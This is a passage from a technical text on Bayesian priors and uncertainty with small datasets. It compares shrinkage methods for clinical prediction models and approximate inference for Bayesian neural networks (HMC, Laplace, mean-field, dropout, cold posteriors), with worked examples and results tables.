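Reversing the sign of the log posterior and multiplying by 2σ² turns it into

|y − Xw|² + λ|w|², with λ = σ²/τ².

This is the training error plus weight decay, so weight decay finds the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior. For a classifier, the corresponding objective is the summed negative log-likelihood (NLL) plus |w|²/(2τ²). Software usually averages the NLL over the n cases, which makes the penalty |w|²/(2nτ²). Keeping the same penalty coefficient for a larger dataset therefore means assuming a narrower prior.

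In the linear model, the most probable weights are also the posterior mean, so keeping only those weights loses the spread but leaves the mean predictions unchanged. In a classifier, the predictions change too. If the output for (1, 1, 0) were a logit, the most probable weights would give a logit of 1 and a probability of 0.73, whatever the value of τ. Averaging the probability over the posterior would give 0.69 with τ = 1 and 0.53 with τ = 10. Weight decay finds only the most probable weights, so it cannot move a prediction towards one half to reflect how little the data constrain the output for that input.

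Averaging does not remove the need for a good prior. In the earlier logistic model with one weight and two training cases, both labels matched the sign of the input, although the true probability of a match is 0.8. The posterior is proportional to

[1/(1 + e^(−w))]² × exp(−w²/(2τ²)).

| Prior standard deviation of w | Probability of a match at the most probable w | Averaged over the posterior | Prior chance that this probability is below 5% or above 95% |
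|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 77% |

Either prior stops the weight from growing without limit, but the first pulls the prediction too close to 0.5 and the second leaves it far too extreme. A standard deviation of 10 amounts to a strong belief that the input almost determines the outcome, although it may look vague and cautious, and two matching labels cannot correct that belief. A prediction of 0.80 would require a standard deviation of about 1.9 if it used the most probable weight, which is equivalent to the earlier penalty of 0.072w², or 2.2 if it were averaged over the possible weights.

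### Priors on functions

A prior on weights affects predictions only through the functions it makes plausible. Suppose f(x) is a weighted sum of features φ₁(x), φ₂(x) and so on, and the weights have the Gaussian prior above. The values of f at any set of inputs are then jointly normal, with covariance

k(x, x′) = τ²[φ₁(x)φ₁(x′) + φ₂(x)φ₂(x′) + …].

A Gaussian process starts from k, called the kernel, and leaves the weights out, so the number of features can even be infinite. Let K contain the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, and let k* contain those between a new input x* and each training input. With a prior mean of zero, the posterior for f(x*) has

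mean = k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y, variance = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k*.

In the three-weight system with τ = 1, the kernel is the dot product of two inputs. K has 2 on its diagonal and 1 elsewhere, and for the input (1, 1, 0) both entries of k* are 1. The formulas give a mean of 1 and a variance of 2 − 2/3 = 4/3, as before.

A common covariance for smooth functions of one input is k(x, x′) = τ² exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)), where the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the function can change. With τ = 1 and a single noise-free observation of 1, the prediction at a distance ℓ from the observation is 0.61, with a standard deviation of 0.80. At a distance of 3ℓ, it is 0.01 with a standard deviation of 1.00, almost the same as the prior's mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1. If ℓ is doubled and the first point stays where it was, the prediction there rises to 0.88 and its standard deviation falls to 0.47.

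The formula for the variance does not include the targets y, so as long as the kernel stays fixed, even very surprising outcomes do not change the stated uncertainty. The computation takes about n³ operations, which is negligible for a few hundred cases. But someone still has to choose τ, ℓ and σ, and a kernel with a separate length scale for each of 30 clinical measurements has more than 30 settings to choose.

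### A score for choosing the prior

The marginal likelihood scores a prior by the probability it gave to the observed targets before any fitting. It averages the fit over the whole prior instead of taking the best fit, and it needs no held-out cases. For a Gaussian process with C = K + σ²I,

ln p(y) = −½yᵀC⁻¹y − ½ ln det C − (n/2) ln 2π.

The first term measures how well the targets fit the prior. The second penalises complexity, because a prior that spreads its probability over a wide range of outcomes gives less to any particular one. The table gives both terms for the three-weight system without noise. The total includes the constant −1.84.

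| Prior standard deviation τ | Fit term | Complexity term | Log marginal likelihood | Standard deviation at (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −4.00 | +0.84 | −5.00 | 0.58 |
| 1 | −1.00 | −0.55 | −3.39 | 1.15 |
| 3 | −0.11 | −2.75 | −4.70 | 3.46 |
| 10 | −0.01 | −5.15 | −7.00 | 11.55 |

The marginal likelihood is highest at τ = 1. With τ = 10, targets have a typical size of 14 under the prior, so the observed 1 and 2 have about a thirty-seventh of the probability density they have with τ = 1. We can therefore use the marginal likelihood to choose an overall scale, which we could not do with training error. This relies on the assumption that the weights have the same scale in every direction, including (1, 1, −1), about which the data contain no information. If that direction had its own scale, the marginal likelihood would be the same for every value of that scale.

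Two targets also give a poor estimate of the overall scale. The evidence against τ = 3 is less than a factor of four. If the weights came from a prior with τ = 1, the estimated τ would fall below 0.32 in a tenth of datasets, and in those datasets the intervals at (1, 1, 0) would be less than a third of the proper width.

### Shrinkage in small clinical samples

Clinical statisticians face the same problem with far fewer parameters. For small samples, they have long recommended shrinkage, which pulls coefficients towards zero. Ridge regression, like weight decay, penalises squared coefficients. The lasso penalises their absolute values and can remove predictors. Uniform shrinkage multiplies all the fitted coefficients by one factor. These three methods need an estimate of how much to shrink, whereas Firth's correction uses a fixed penalty designed to remove the small-sample bias of logistic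 regression.

Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues (2020), in *Regression shrinkage methods for clinical prediction models do not guarantee improved performance*, simulated 60 scenarios with 1,000 training datasets each. Each scenario had 5 useful predictors, 10 useful predictors, or 5 useful and 5 useless ones. The event rate was 10% or 50%, and the number of events per predictor ranged from 3 to 50, so the training sets had 30 to 5,000 patients. The researchers measured each model's calibration slope on a million simulated patients, which made noise from the test set negligible.

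On average, shrinkage brought the slope closer to 1. Unshrunk logistic regression had the lowest median slopes, while ridge regression with a cross-validated penalty overcorrected when there were few events per predictor, with medians above 1. In single datasets, the slope was often further from 1 than these medians. The table shows the typical factor by which the slope was above or below 1, converted from the root-mean-square error of its logarithm, for the scenarios with five uncorrelated useful predictors and a 50% event rate. A factor of 2 corresponds to a slope of 0.5 or 2.

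| Patients (events per predictor) | No shrinkage | Ridge | Lasso | Uniform, bootstrap estimate | Firth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (3) | 3.5 | 9.3 | 57 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 50 (5) | 2.0 | 4.0 | 18 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 (10) | 1.46 | 1.42 | 1.38 | 1.32 | 1.36 |
| 200 (20) | 1.26 | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| 500 (50) | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.13 |

With 30 or 50 patients, ridge and lasso made calibration much less reliable, and with 100 or more they helped only a little. The lasso's factors are so large partly because the researchers assigned a slope of 10 whenever it dropped every predictor. Uncorrelated predictors are also an unfavourable case for ridge and lasso. Across all the scenarios, shrinkage usually reduced calibration error, and bootstrap uniform shrinkage and Firth's correction always did.

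Except for Firth's correction, the methods also tended to shrink least in the datasets that needed it most. A simple formula for the uniform shrinkage factor shows how this can happen:

s = (χ² − p)/χ²,

where p is the number of candidate predictors and χ² measures how much they improve the fit to the training data. With ten predictors, a χ² of 20 halves the coefficients, while a χ² of 40 keeps three quarters of their size. If the higher value is due to luck, the coefficients are exaggerated and need more shrinkage, but the formula applies less. The marginal likelihood has the same weakness, since targets that are large by chance lead to a large estimate of τ.

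A real model for ovarian cancer also shows how shrinkage can worsen calibration. Its developers considered 52 parameters with only 191 malignant cases among 754 patients, which should have caused overfitting. Yet the unshrunk model had a calibration slope of 1.09 on 312 other patients, close to the ideal of 1. The formula gives a shrinkage factor of 0.89, which would have raised the slope to 1.22. Both slopes are imprecise because only 75 of the 312 patients had cancer.

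Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021) reached similar conclusions in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*. They used 5 useful and 15 useless predictors, with half the patients having the event, and 500 datasets at each sample size from 100 to 1,000. Some methods had slopes from about 0 to 5 in the smallest samples, while most slopes in large samples lay between roughly 0.8 and 1.2.

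The uncertainty in the shrinkage factor also affected individual predictions of blood pressure. With 262 people and seven predictors, the bootstrap estimated the factor at 0.94, with a 95% interval from 0.77 to 1.18. With a random 50 of those people, the estimate was 0.78 and the interval ran from 0.43 to 1.21. Moving the factor from one end of this wider interval to the other changed the predictions for ten people by more than 10 mmHg, and for three of them by more than 15.

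### One patient can decide the penalty

A single patient's outcome can make cross-validation go wrong. In *To tune or not to tune*, Šinkovec, Heinze and colleagues (2021) constructed two datasets of 100 patients with one yes-or-no predictor. In both, 9 of the 80 patients with the predictor had the event. Of the 20 without it, none had the event in the first dataset and one did in the second.

Without a penalty, leaving out any of the 20 patients in the first dataset still gives a predicted risk of zero, which is correct every time. Cross-validation therefore chose the weakest penalty available. In the second dataset, leaving out the one patient with the event also gives a predicted risk of zero, but that prediction is wrong, so the NLL is infinite. Avoiding that error required the strongest penalty available.

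| | Coefficient, first dataset | Coefficient, second dataset | Risk without the predictor, first dataset | Risk without the predictor, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty chosen by cross-validation | 13.94 | 0.06 | 0% | 10% |
| Prior variance fixed at 1/2 | 1.54 | 0.65 | 3% | 6% |

The fixed prior corresponds to being 95% confident, before seeing the data, that a one-standard-deviation increase in the predictor multiplies the odds of the event by between 1/4 and 4. When Šinkovec and colleagues generated 500 datasets of this kind, cross-validation chose the weakest penalty in 42% of them and the strongest in 38%. The middle half of the calibration slopes ranged from 0.07 to 18.4 with cross-validation, compared with 0.6 to 1.6 with the fixed prior.

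Their larger simulation covered 88 scenarios with 100 to 1,000 patients. In most scenarios, the tuned penalties were negatively correlated with the penalties that would have predicted best. The fixed prior gave steadier slopes, but it shrank too little when the true effects were moderate or the model included useless predictors. With useless predictors, cross-validation often gave more accurate probabilities. Fixing the prior replaces an unstable estimate with an assumption that may be wrong, though clinicians can discuss an odds ratio of 4 before anyone collects the data.

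### Better estimates of the penalty

Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2024), in *Penalized Regression Methods With Modified Cross‐Validation and Bootstrap Tuning*, attribute part of the trouble to the way cross-validation works. With ten folds, it chooses the penalty for models trained on 90% of the data, and smaller samples need more shrinkage. Their remedy has four steps:

1. Draw cases from the dataset with replacement until there are 10/9 times as many as in the original.
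2. Run ordinary ten-fold cross-validation on them, so that each model trains on as many cases as the original dataset contains.
3. Repeat this about 100 times and choose the penalty with the lowest average error.
4. Fit the final model to the original data with that penalty.

In simulations with 12 predictors, 5 of them useful, and 900 patients, ridge and lasso tuned in this way had a slope between 0.9 and 1.1 in about 65% of datasets, compared with 46% for unshrunk regression. With 680 patients, the figures were 53% and 35%. Bootstrap uniform shrinkage did equally well. These results weaken the case against shrinkage for samples of several hundred, but Pavlou and colleagues do not recommend the method as a substitute for an adequate sample. The method also fails when the predictors can separate the two outcomes perfectly, as a large network usually can in a small dataset.

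Even 65% may be too low for clinical use. Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026) propose, in *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, simulating the entire procedure, including the choice of penalty, before a study begins to find how many patients the study needs. One of their example targets is a probability above 90% that the slope will lie between 0.9 and 1.1.

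### Information from earlier studies

An informative prior brings in data that the small study lacks. Suppose earlier studies put the log odds ratio of a predictor at 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and a new study of 50 patients estimates 2.0 with a standard error of 0.8. Weighting each value by the inverse of its variance gives

(0.7/0.3² + 2.0/0.8²)/(1/0.3² + 1/0.8²) = 0.86,

with a standard deviation of 0.28. If the new patients resemble the earlier ones, this is a large gain in precision. If the true value in the new population is 2.0, the 95% interval of 0.31 to 1.41 is both narrow and wrong. Widening the prior's standard deviation to 1.0 to allow for differences between populations gives 1.49, with a standard deviation of 0.62. Simulations in *Choosing informative priors in Bayesian regression models* (2026) show the pull of a narrow prior fading as the sample grows, as it did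 for the coin.

Earlier research can also help without supplying any numbers. Van de Wiel, Leday and colleagues (2025), in *Alternatives to default shrinkage methods can improve prediction accuracy, calibration, and coverage*, predicted blood pressure from 12 real predictors and 5 columns of random numbers. They drew 400 small training sets from a cohort of 21,570 people and treated a regression on the whole cohort as the truth. One version of ridge regression had two penalties, one for age, sex and body mass index, which previous studies had linked to blood pressure, and one for everything else. With 100 people, its mean squared error was 16% lower than with a single penalty. With 50, it was as accurate as single-penalty ridge with about 85 people or unshrunk regression with about 135. Assigning predictors to the two groups at random was, on average, no worse than using a single penalty.

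When data are scarce, Van Calster and colleagues suggest discarding predictors in advance, if that is clinically acceptable. van de Wiel and colleagues reply that discarding a predictor is an extreme prior, equivalent to an infinite penalty on its coefficient. A strong but finite penalty also shrinks the coefficient toward zero, but lets it move away from zero if the data support that strongly enough. Their argument is persuasive for prediction error, but it does not address the concern about unstable calibration.

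### Averaging over the prior's scale

A hierarchical model gives τ its own prior and averages over the values that remain plausible, instead of choosing one. If this prior gives equal weight to every tenfold range of τ, such as 0.1 to 1 and 1 to 10, the three-weight system's prediction at (1, 1, 0) follows a Student t distribution with two degrees of freedom, centred on 1. Its 95% interval runs from −4.0 to 6.0, whereas fixing τ at its best estimate of 1 gives −1.3 to 3.3. The interval more than doubles because two targets provide so little information about the scale. With 30 noise-free targets, the same correction would widen the interval by only about 4%. Averaging over τ still assumes that the undetermined direction has the same scale as the others.

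van de Wiel and colleagues tested this kind of averaging with a half-Cauchy prior on τ, which has a median of 1 and a long tail. They checked whether 95% intervals contained the expected blood pressure according to the full cohort. With 100 people, the two-penalty method's intervals had a coverage of only 88%, even though they already included a correction for uncertainty about the penalties. Averaging over the two scales raised coverage to 95% and made the intervals 17% wider. With 320 people, coverage rose from 92% to 96%. For a single shared penalty there was nothing to repair, because ordinary ridge already covered 95% with 100 people and averaging raised this to 97%.

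Averaging improved the calibration slopes less. With 100 people and one shared scale, the slopes varied widely with or without averaging. Giving each coefficient its own scale removed most of the shrinkage on strong predictors, which improved calibration over unshrunk regression but gave less accurate predictions than a shared scale. In a simulation of yes-or-no outcomes with 100 patients and five predictors, separate scales did better than Firth's correction when the predictors were weak and about as well when they were moderate or strong. The fixed prior variance of 1/2 shrank the coefficients too much when the predictors were strong. That comparison used only 50 training sets, too few to show much about how often the method fails badly in a single dataset.

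## How reliable are Bayesian neural networks on small datasets?

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights and averages its predictions over it. This distribution, the posterior, has an exact formula for the linear models of the last section but has to be approximated for neural networks. Their uncertainty estimates therefore depend on the approximation as well as the prior, and both matter a great deal when there are few data. In a chemistry comparison with 1,265 training structures, two Bayesian networks that differed mainly in the approximation had calibration errors of 0.05 and 0.27, and the better-calibrated network made larger prediction errors.

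### What a Gaussian prior on weights implies

The usual prior makes all weights independent and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. Nobody has an opinion about a single weight, so the only way to judge τ is by the functions that it makes plausible. Take a network with one hidden layer of M ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one on unchanged. Before any data, its output at an input x has mean 0 and variance

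Mτ⁴|x|²/2.

For 30 standardised clinical measurements, |x|² is about 30. With 100 hidden units and τ = 1, the output has a standard deviation of 39. If the output is a logit, about 94% of the networks drawn from this prior predict a risk below 5% or above 95% for a typical patient. Each further hidden layer of 100 units multiplies the standard deviation by seven.

Setting τ² to 2/M in the hidden layers stops this growth with depth, but deep networks have a second problem. If two inputs have a correlation of ρ, a wide ReLU layer changes it to

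[√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)]/π.

The outputs for two patients with unrelated measurements (ρ = 0) have a prior correlation of 0.32 with one hidden layer, 0.60 with three and 0.87 with ten. A deep network drawn from the prior therefore gives nearly the same output for every patient. A value of τ that suits one architecture can be badly wrong for a wider or deeper one, and a few dozen cases are too few to estimate τ well.

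Another option is to put the prior on the network's structure. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses networks in which each hidden unit depends on a small, explicit set of inputs. The prior probability of K units is proportional to exp(−C₀K ln n), so with C₀ = 1 and 200 cases, each extra unit makes the network 200 times less probable before seeing the data. A second prior makes units that combine many inputs rarer. Clinicians can discuss whether three measurements are likely to interact more easily than they can discuss τ. Park and colleagues prove that the posterior settles on the true function as the data grow without limit, but this guarantees little for 200 cases.

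### What extra weights do to the posterior

Suppose a prediction is a slope times x, but the network builds the slope from M products of weights,

slope = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_Mv_M.

The model uses 2M weights, in M pairs (uᵢ, vᵢ), to represent a single slope, the sum of the products uᵢvᵢ. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb et al., 2026) derives the posterior when the data fix this slope at β. Reversing the signs of both weights in a pair leaves the slope unchanged, so every weight has a posterior mean of 0. Each weight's variance approaches the prior variance τ² as M grows, so the data's effect is hard to see in any single weight. The effect appears in the covariance between the two weights of each pair, which is only β/M, and the M covariances add up to β.

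ReLU networks behave similarly. If a smaller network could fit the data, a larger one can replace each of the smaller network's units with several copies. Multiplying a copy's incoming and outgoing weights by √s makes it produce a fraction s of the original unit's output. As long as the fractions add up to 1, they can vary without changing the function or the prior density of the weights. In directions that leave the training predictions unchanged, the posterior keeps the prior's variance, as it did exactly in the three-weight model. Kobialka and colleagues call this prior conformity.

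Researchers checked the theory with very long sampling runs on networks with four hidden layers. One run produced 8 million samples for the ionosphere dataset (351 cases), and another produced 10 million for airfoil (1,503 cases). In the middle layers, the distributions of individual weights closely matched the Gaussian prior, but in the first and last layers they were narrower or had several peaks. On airfoil, the weights were also correlated in intricate ways, and the researchers saw no sign that the network was failing to learn from its data. An approximation that drops these correlations can lose much of what the network has learned.

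### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws weights from the posterior by simulating a ball that rolls over a landscape whose height is minus the log posterior:

1. Draw a random momentum for every weight.
2. Move all the weights in many small steps, and update the momentum at each step from the gradient of the log posterior.
3. Accept the new weights with probability min(1, exp(−ΔH)), where ΔH is the increase in total energy caused by the finite step size. Otherwise keep the old ones.
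4. Repeat, and average the predictions over all the weights visited.

If a Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chain runs long enough, the weights it samples follow the exact posterior, so the method is the usual reference for judging others. Every small step needs the gradient over the whole training set. This takes little computation for 200 patients and a small network, but in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used 512 specialised processors to run the method on image networks. Variants that need less computation estimate the gradient from a few cases at a time and usually skip the acceptance step, so they sample the posterior only approximately.

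A chain can also stay in one region and miss others that fit equally well. Kobialka and colleagues show that chains can get stuck in ReLU networks because the gradient vanishes when every hidden unit outputs zero. For a network with one positive input, M hidden units and no offsets, the probability of this is 1/2ᴹ, which is 1/4 with two hidden units and 1/1,024 with ten. In their experiments, the log score of the averaged predictions stopped improving after about 10 to 20 chains with different starting points. This suggests that sampling is practical for small networks, although the score could also level off if every chain missed the same region.

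### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a network trained with weight decay, whose weights w* are the most probable ones, at least locally. It places a normal distribution around them with covariance

S = (JᵀΛJ + I/τ²)⁻¹.

Each row of J contains the derivatives of the output for one training case with respect to all the weights. Λ is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/σ² for a numeric outcome with noise variance σ², or p(1 − p) for a yes-or-no outcome. This is the linear model's formula with J in place of the inputs.

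The method needs only one training run, but the matrix S has a row and a column for every weight. For Miller and Blume's large network, which has 33,841 weights, S has 1.1 billion entries and takes up 4.6 gigabytes. With a million weights it would take up four terabytes, so users of large networks keep only part of the matrix, such as its diagonal or the block for the last layer.

The normal distribution used in the Laplace approximation extends in straight lines, but the weights that fit the data often lie on a curve. For example, if a network predicts uvx and the data fix the slope uv at 1, the most probable weights are u = v = 1. The approximation keeps the prior's full variance along the direction (1, −1), where moving a distance s changes the slope to 1 − s²/2. If the prior's standard deviation τ is 1, the average slope is therefore 0.5 instead of 1, and if τ = 2, it is −1. Linearised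 Laplace avoids this error by replacing the network with its tangent at w*, which keeps the slope at 1 in this direction.

Linearisation still describes the model only near one trained solution. Also, when a classifier has memorised its labels and predicts probabilities near 0 or 1, p(1 − p) is close to zero for every training case. The data then barely narrow the prior, and the choice of τ determines almost all of the reported uncertainty.

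### Variational inference

Variational inference chooses a simple family of distributions and looks for the member q that is closest to the posterior. Training maximises

ELBO = average over q of ln p(data | w) − KL(q ‖ prior),

where the second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from the prior. The most common family is mean-field, in which every weight has its own independent normal distribution. It doubles the number of values to learn. Each training step draws random weights from q and adjusts the means and standard deviations by gradient descent, which makes training noisier and often slower than usual.

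Assuming that the weights are independent can make the uncertainty much too small. In the earlier system of three weights and two observations, with τ = 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the prediction at (1, 1, 0) has a standard deviation of 1.16 under the exact posterior but only 0.14 under the best mean-field approximation. The exact posterior is long and thin along (1, 1, −1). A product of independent distributions cannot align with that direction, so q becomes narrow in every direction to fit inside the posterior.

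In wide networks, the opposite can happen. In the earlier example, where the slope is built from M products, giving each weight a prior variance of 1/√M gives the slope a prior variance of 1 for any M. Suppose the data are a single observation at x = 1 with target 1 and noise variance 0.1. The exact posterior for the slope is then about 0.91 ± 0.30. A mean-field q has no covariances, so it can produce an average slope b only by moving the means of the weights away from zero. This raises the KL term by at least b√M, while the better fit improves the first term by at most 10b. With 100 products or more, the best q therefore has an average slope of zero. For M = 100 the slope is 0 ± 0.92, almost the same as the prior's 0 ± 1. With ten identical observations, the threshold rises to 10,000 products, so a small dataset stops affecting the average slope at a much smaller network width than a large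 dataset does.

Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* that the predictions of the best mean-field approximation return to those of the prior as the network gets wider. The proof covers fully connected networks with normally distributed noise and odd activation functions, such as tanh. Its bounds are too loose to show how wide an ordinary network must be for this to happen, and the result need not hold for activation functions that are not odd, such as ReLU.

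### Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout takes a network trained with dropout and keeps switching off random units when it predicts. The average of, say, 100 such predictions is the forecast, and their spread is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The method adds almost no computation to training. But the spread depends heavily on the dropout rate, which the user chooses. If every training case appeared ten times, the average training loss would not change, so the fitted weights and the spread would stay the same, whereas an exact posterior would become narrower.

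Dropout also misses uncertainty between clusters of data. For a network with one hidden layer that keeps each unit with probability q,

variance of the output = q(1 − q) × [v₁²h₁(x)² + … + v_M²h_M(x)²],

where h_m(x) is the output of ReLU unit m and v_m is its outgoing weight, scaled for dropout. Every h_m(x)² is a convex function of x, and so is their sum. On a straight line between two patients, the variance therefore never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends. A Gaussian process with a length scale of 1 and noise-free observations at −2 and 2 has a standard deviation of 0 at both points and 0.98 halfway between them. A dropout network that is certain at both points must also be certain halfway. If a study recruited only young and very old patients, the network could be as confident about the middle-aged as about the people it was trained on.

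*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2020) proves that two common approximations, mean-field Gaussian inference and Monte Carlo dropout, can underestimate uncertainty in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. In some simple cases, neither can be much more uncertain in the gap between two separated groups of data points than it is near the points themselves. Deeper networks can represent this uncertainty in principle, but in the paper's experiments variational training often failed to find it.

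### Two variational networks with little data

Interatomic potentials predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms, which would otherwise take a computationally demanding quantum calculation. In *Bayesian Neural Networks versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, Farris, Artrith and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to make this prediction on 1,265 or 6,330 structures of titanium dioxide and tested them on another 781. Each network had 2,642 weights, about two per structure in the smaller set, although each structure provided the forces on its atoms as training targets as well as its energy.

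The comparison was between a deep ensemble of five networks and two variational networks. One was a mean-field network trained with local reparametrisation, which makes the gradients steadier by adding noise to each unit's inputs instead of to each weight. The other was a radial network, which draws a random direction for its weights and one random distance for all of them, so that they vary together. The calibration error in the table is the root-mean-square gap between the stated and observed coverage of the prediction intervals. Energies are in meV per atom, and all values are averages over five runs.

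| Training structures | Method | Mean absolute error | NLL | Calibration error | Average stated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,265 | Mean-field | 54 | −0.5 | 0.27 | 115 |
| 1,265 | Radial | 77 | 58 | 0.05 | 45 |
| 1,265 | Deep ensemble | 35 | −3.3 | 0.20 | 46 |
| 6,330 | Mean-field | 21 | −2.9 | 0.13 | 41 |
| 6,330 | Radial | 21 | −2.2 | 0.06 | 21 |
| 6,330 | Deep ensemble | 6 | −4.2 | 0.10 | 11 |

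With 1,265 structures, the radial network had by far the best calibration error but also by far the worst NLL. This is possible because the calibration error depends on coverage, which counts only whether a value falls inside an interval. A value ten standard deviations from its prediction counts as one miss, but it adds about 50 to the NLL sum. The radial network made a few enormous errors, which raised its root-mean-square error to 466, and it predicted small uncertainties for them. The mean-field network's intervals were probably too wide for most structures, since its mean absolute error was 54, while normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 115 would have a mean absolute error of about 92.

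The ensemble's predicted uncertainty also tracked the actual error best, with a rank correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.28 for the mean-field network and 0.19 for the radial one. The variational networks did better on the largest force errors, with root-mean-square errors of 1.65 and 1.43 eV/Å, compared with 2.64 for the ensemble. Farris and colleagues attribute this to the prior. The ensemble's force intervals were still much better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.15, compared with 0.42 and 0.54.

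The radial network was less well calibrated in other settings. On QM7, a set of 7,165 small organic molecules, 80% of them used for training, its calibration error was 0.25, compared with 0.15 for the mean-field network and 0.14 for the ensemble. On the full titanium dioxide data, training on energies alone raised its calibration error from 0.06 to 0.19. With 1,265 structures, the same change lowered its NLL from 58 to −2.15, so the breakdown came from fitting energies and forces together. The five runs used different random seeds but the same training structures, so they don't show how much the results would vary with another small sample.

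The variational networks did not clearly save computing time either. Training on 1,265 structures took a total of 0.35 hours for the mean-field network, 0.10 for the radial one and 0.16 for all five members of the ensemble. Predicting the test set took the variational networks more than 20 times as long, because each prediction averages 20 draws of the weights.

### Small regression tables

Developers of these methods usually test them on small regression datasets from the UCI repository. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2017) compared ensembles of five networks with published results for Monte Carlo dropout. On Yacht, with 308 cases, dropout had a lower root-mean-square error than the ensemble (1.11 against 1.58) but a worse negative log-likelihood, or NLL (1.55 against 1.18). The same was true on Energy,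 with 768 cases, where dropout's error was 1.66 against 2.09 and its NLL was 1.99 against 1.38. The ensemble's networks predicted a separate noise level for each case, while dropout used one level for the whole dataset, so the ensemble's better NLL may come from its noise model rather than from better treatment of the weights. Zhan and colleagues, in the comparison described earlier, also found that neither dropout nor ensembles were better overall.

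### Six classifiers far from their data

Grefsrud and colleagues used simulated data, so they knew the true probability at every point. Each case had two features and belonged to one of two overlapping, circular classes. They trained six methods on 250 to 10,000 cases. Four used neural networks: an ensemble, an ensemble with a modified loss, Monte Carlo dropout, and evidential deep learning, in which one network outputs a distribution over the class probabilities. The other two were a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture, which models the density of the data in each class.

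All six were reasonably well calibrated where training data were plentiful, and they improved with more data. The results for the smallest samples overstate how well the neural methods would do in practice, because the researchers trained each one 20 times and kept the run with the lowest loss on 5,000 validation cases. Someone with only 250 cases could not select a run this way.

Far from the training data, the ReLU networks gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, usually with almost no uncertainty, while the Gaussian process gave probabilities near 0.5 with high uncertainty. Far enough out, a ReLU network is a linear function of its inputs, so its logit usually keeps growing in magnitude with distance. All the members of an ensemble, or all the dropout samples, can then give nearly the same extreme probability. Replacing ReLU with tanh helped only some of the methods, and only on some datasets.

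An extreme probability in these regions is not always an error. On one of the two main datasets, the networks' probabilities at the edge of the test data closely matched the true ones, while the Gaussian process's were not extreme enough. The networks happened to extrapolate in the right direction, but their reported uncertainty did not show that they were extrapolating. The Gaussian process failed in a different test, where both classes had the same distribution. As data accumulated, its estimated prior variance shrank towards zero, which reduced its reported uncertainty everywhere. Evidential deep learning's average uncertainty on ordinary test cases rose with more data, when it should have fallen.

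### The dispute over cold posteriors

If the prior and the likelihood are right, averaging over the exact posterior gives the best predictions on average. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) found something different in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* They sampled the weights of image and text classifiers from

p(w | data)^(1/T), rescaled to a probability distribution.

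The averaged networks predicted worse than a single network trained in the usual way when T = 1, which gives the ordinary posterior, but better at temperatures well below 1. Using one of these "cold" posteriors is equivalent to counting every training case 1/T times and narrowing the prior. For the coin that landed heads in all three tosses, a flat prior and T = 1/10 give the same posterior as 30 heads in 30 tosses at T = 1, so the predicted probability of heads rises from 0.80 to 0.97.

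Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior explained the advantage of cold posteriors. Each network drawn from it assigned almost every image to the same class, as expected from the correlations calculated above for deep ReLU networks. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021), Fortuin, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tested priors modelled on the weights of trained networks. These priors reduced the advantage of cold posteriors in fully connected networks but slightly increased it in one type of image network, so more realistic priors do not solve the problem in general.

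In *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks*, Aitchison (2020) attributed the cold posterior effect to the likelihood. Benchmark designers often keep only images whose labels several people agree on. If three people independently choose between two labels, and each is right with probability 0.8, a label they all agree on is right with probability 0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.2³), or 98.5%. That label carries as much information as three ordinary ones, and counting it three times is equivalent to using a temperature of T = 1/3.

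Izmailov and colleagues linked the benefit of cooling to data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped or mirrored copies of each image. Without augmentation, cooling gave no benefit in their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs. Augmentation gives the network extra information about which changes leave an image's class the same, but the usual likelihood still counts each image only once.

Poor approximation is the remaining possible explanation for why cooling helps. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo results suggest it is unlikely to be the main cause in sampled image networks, since the samplers that use less compute also needed no cooling without augmentation. It is a better explanation for mean-field networks. In the example with 100 products, cooling by multiplying the KL term by 0.1 partly corrects the error from ignoring covariances, raising the average slope from 0 to between 0.8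 and 0.9, close to the exact value of 0.91.

Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) tested three of these explanations separately in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior in the Cold Posterior Effect*. They found that a bad prior, augmentation and artificially strong curation could each produce the effect alone, so a single remedy is unlikely. A bad prior is the most relevant cause for small clinical datasets, because a few cases cannot outweigh it. The curation explanation does not justify cooling a model of noisy, unfiltered outcomes, and cooling would make its probabilities more extreme. A temperature chosen on a few dozen held-out cases is also as uncertain as the scaling temperatures discussed earlier.

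### How fast the stated uncertainty shrinks

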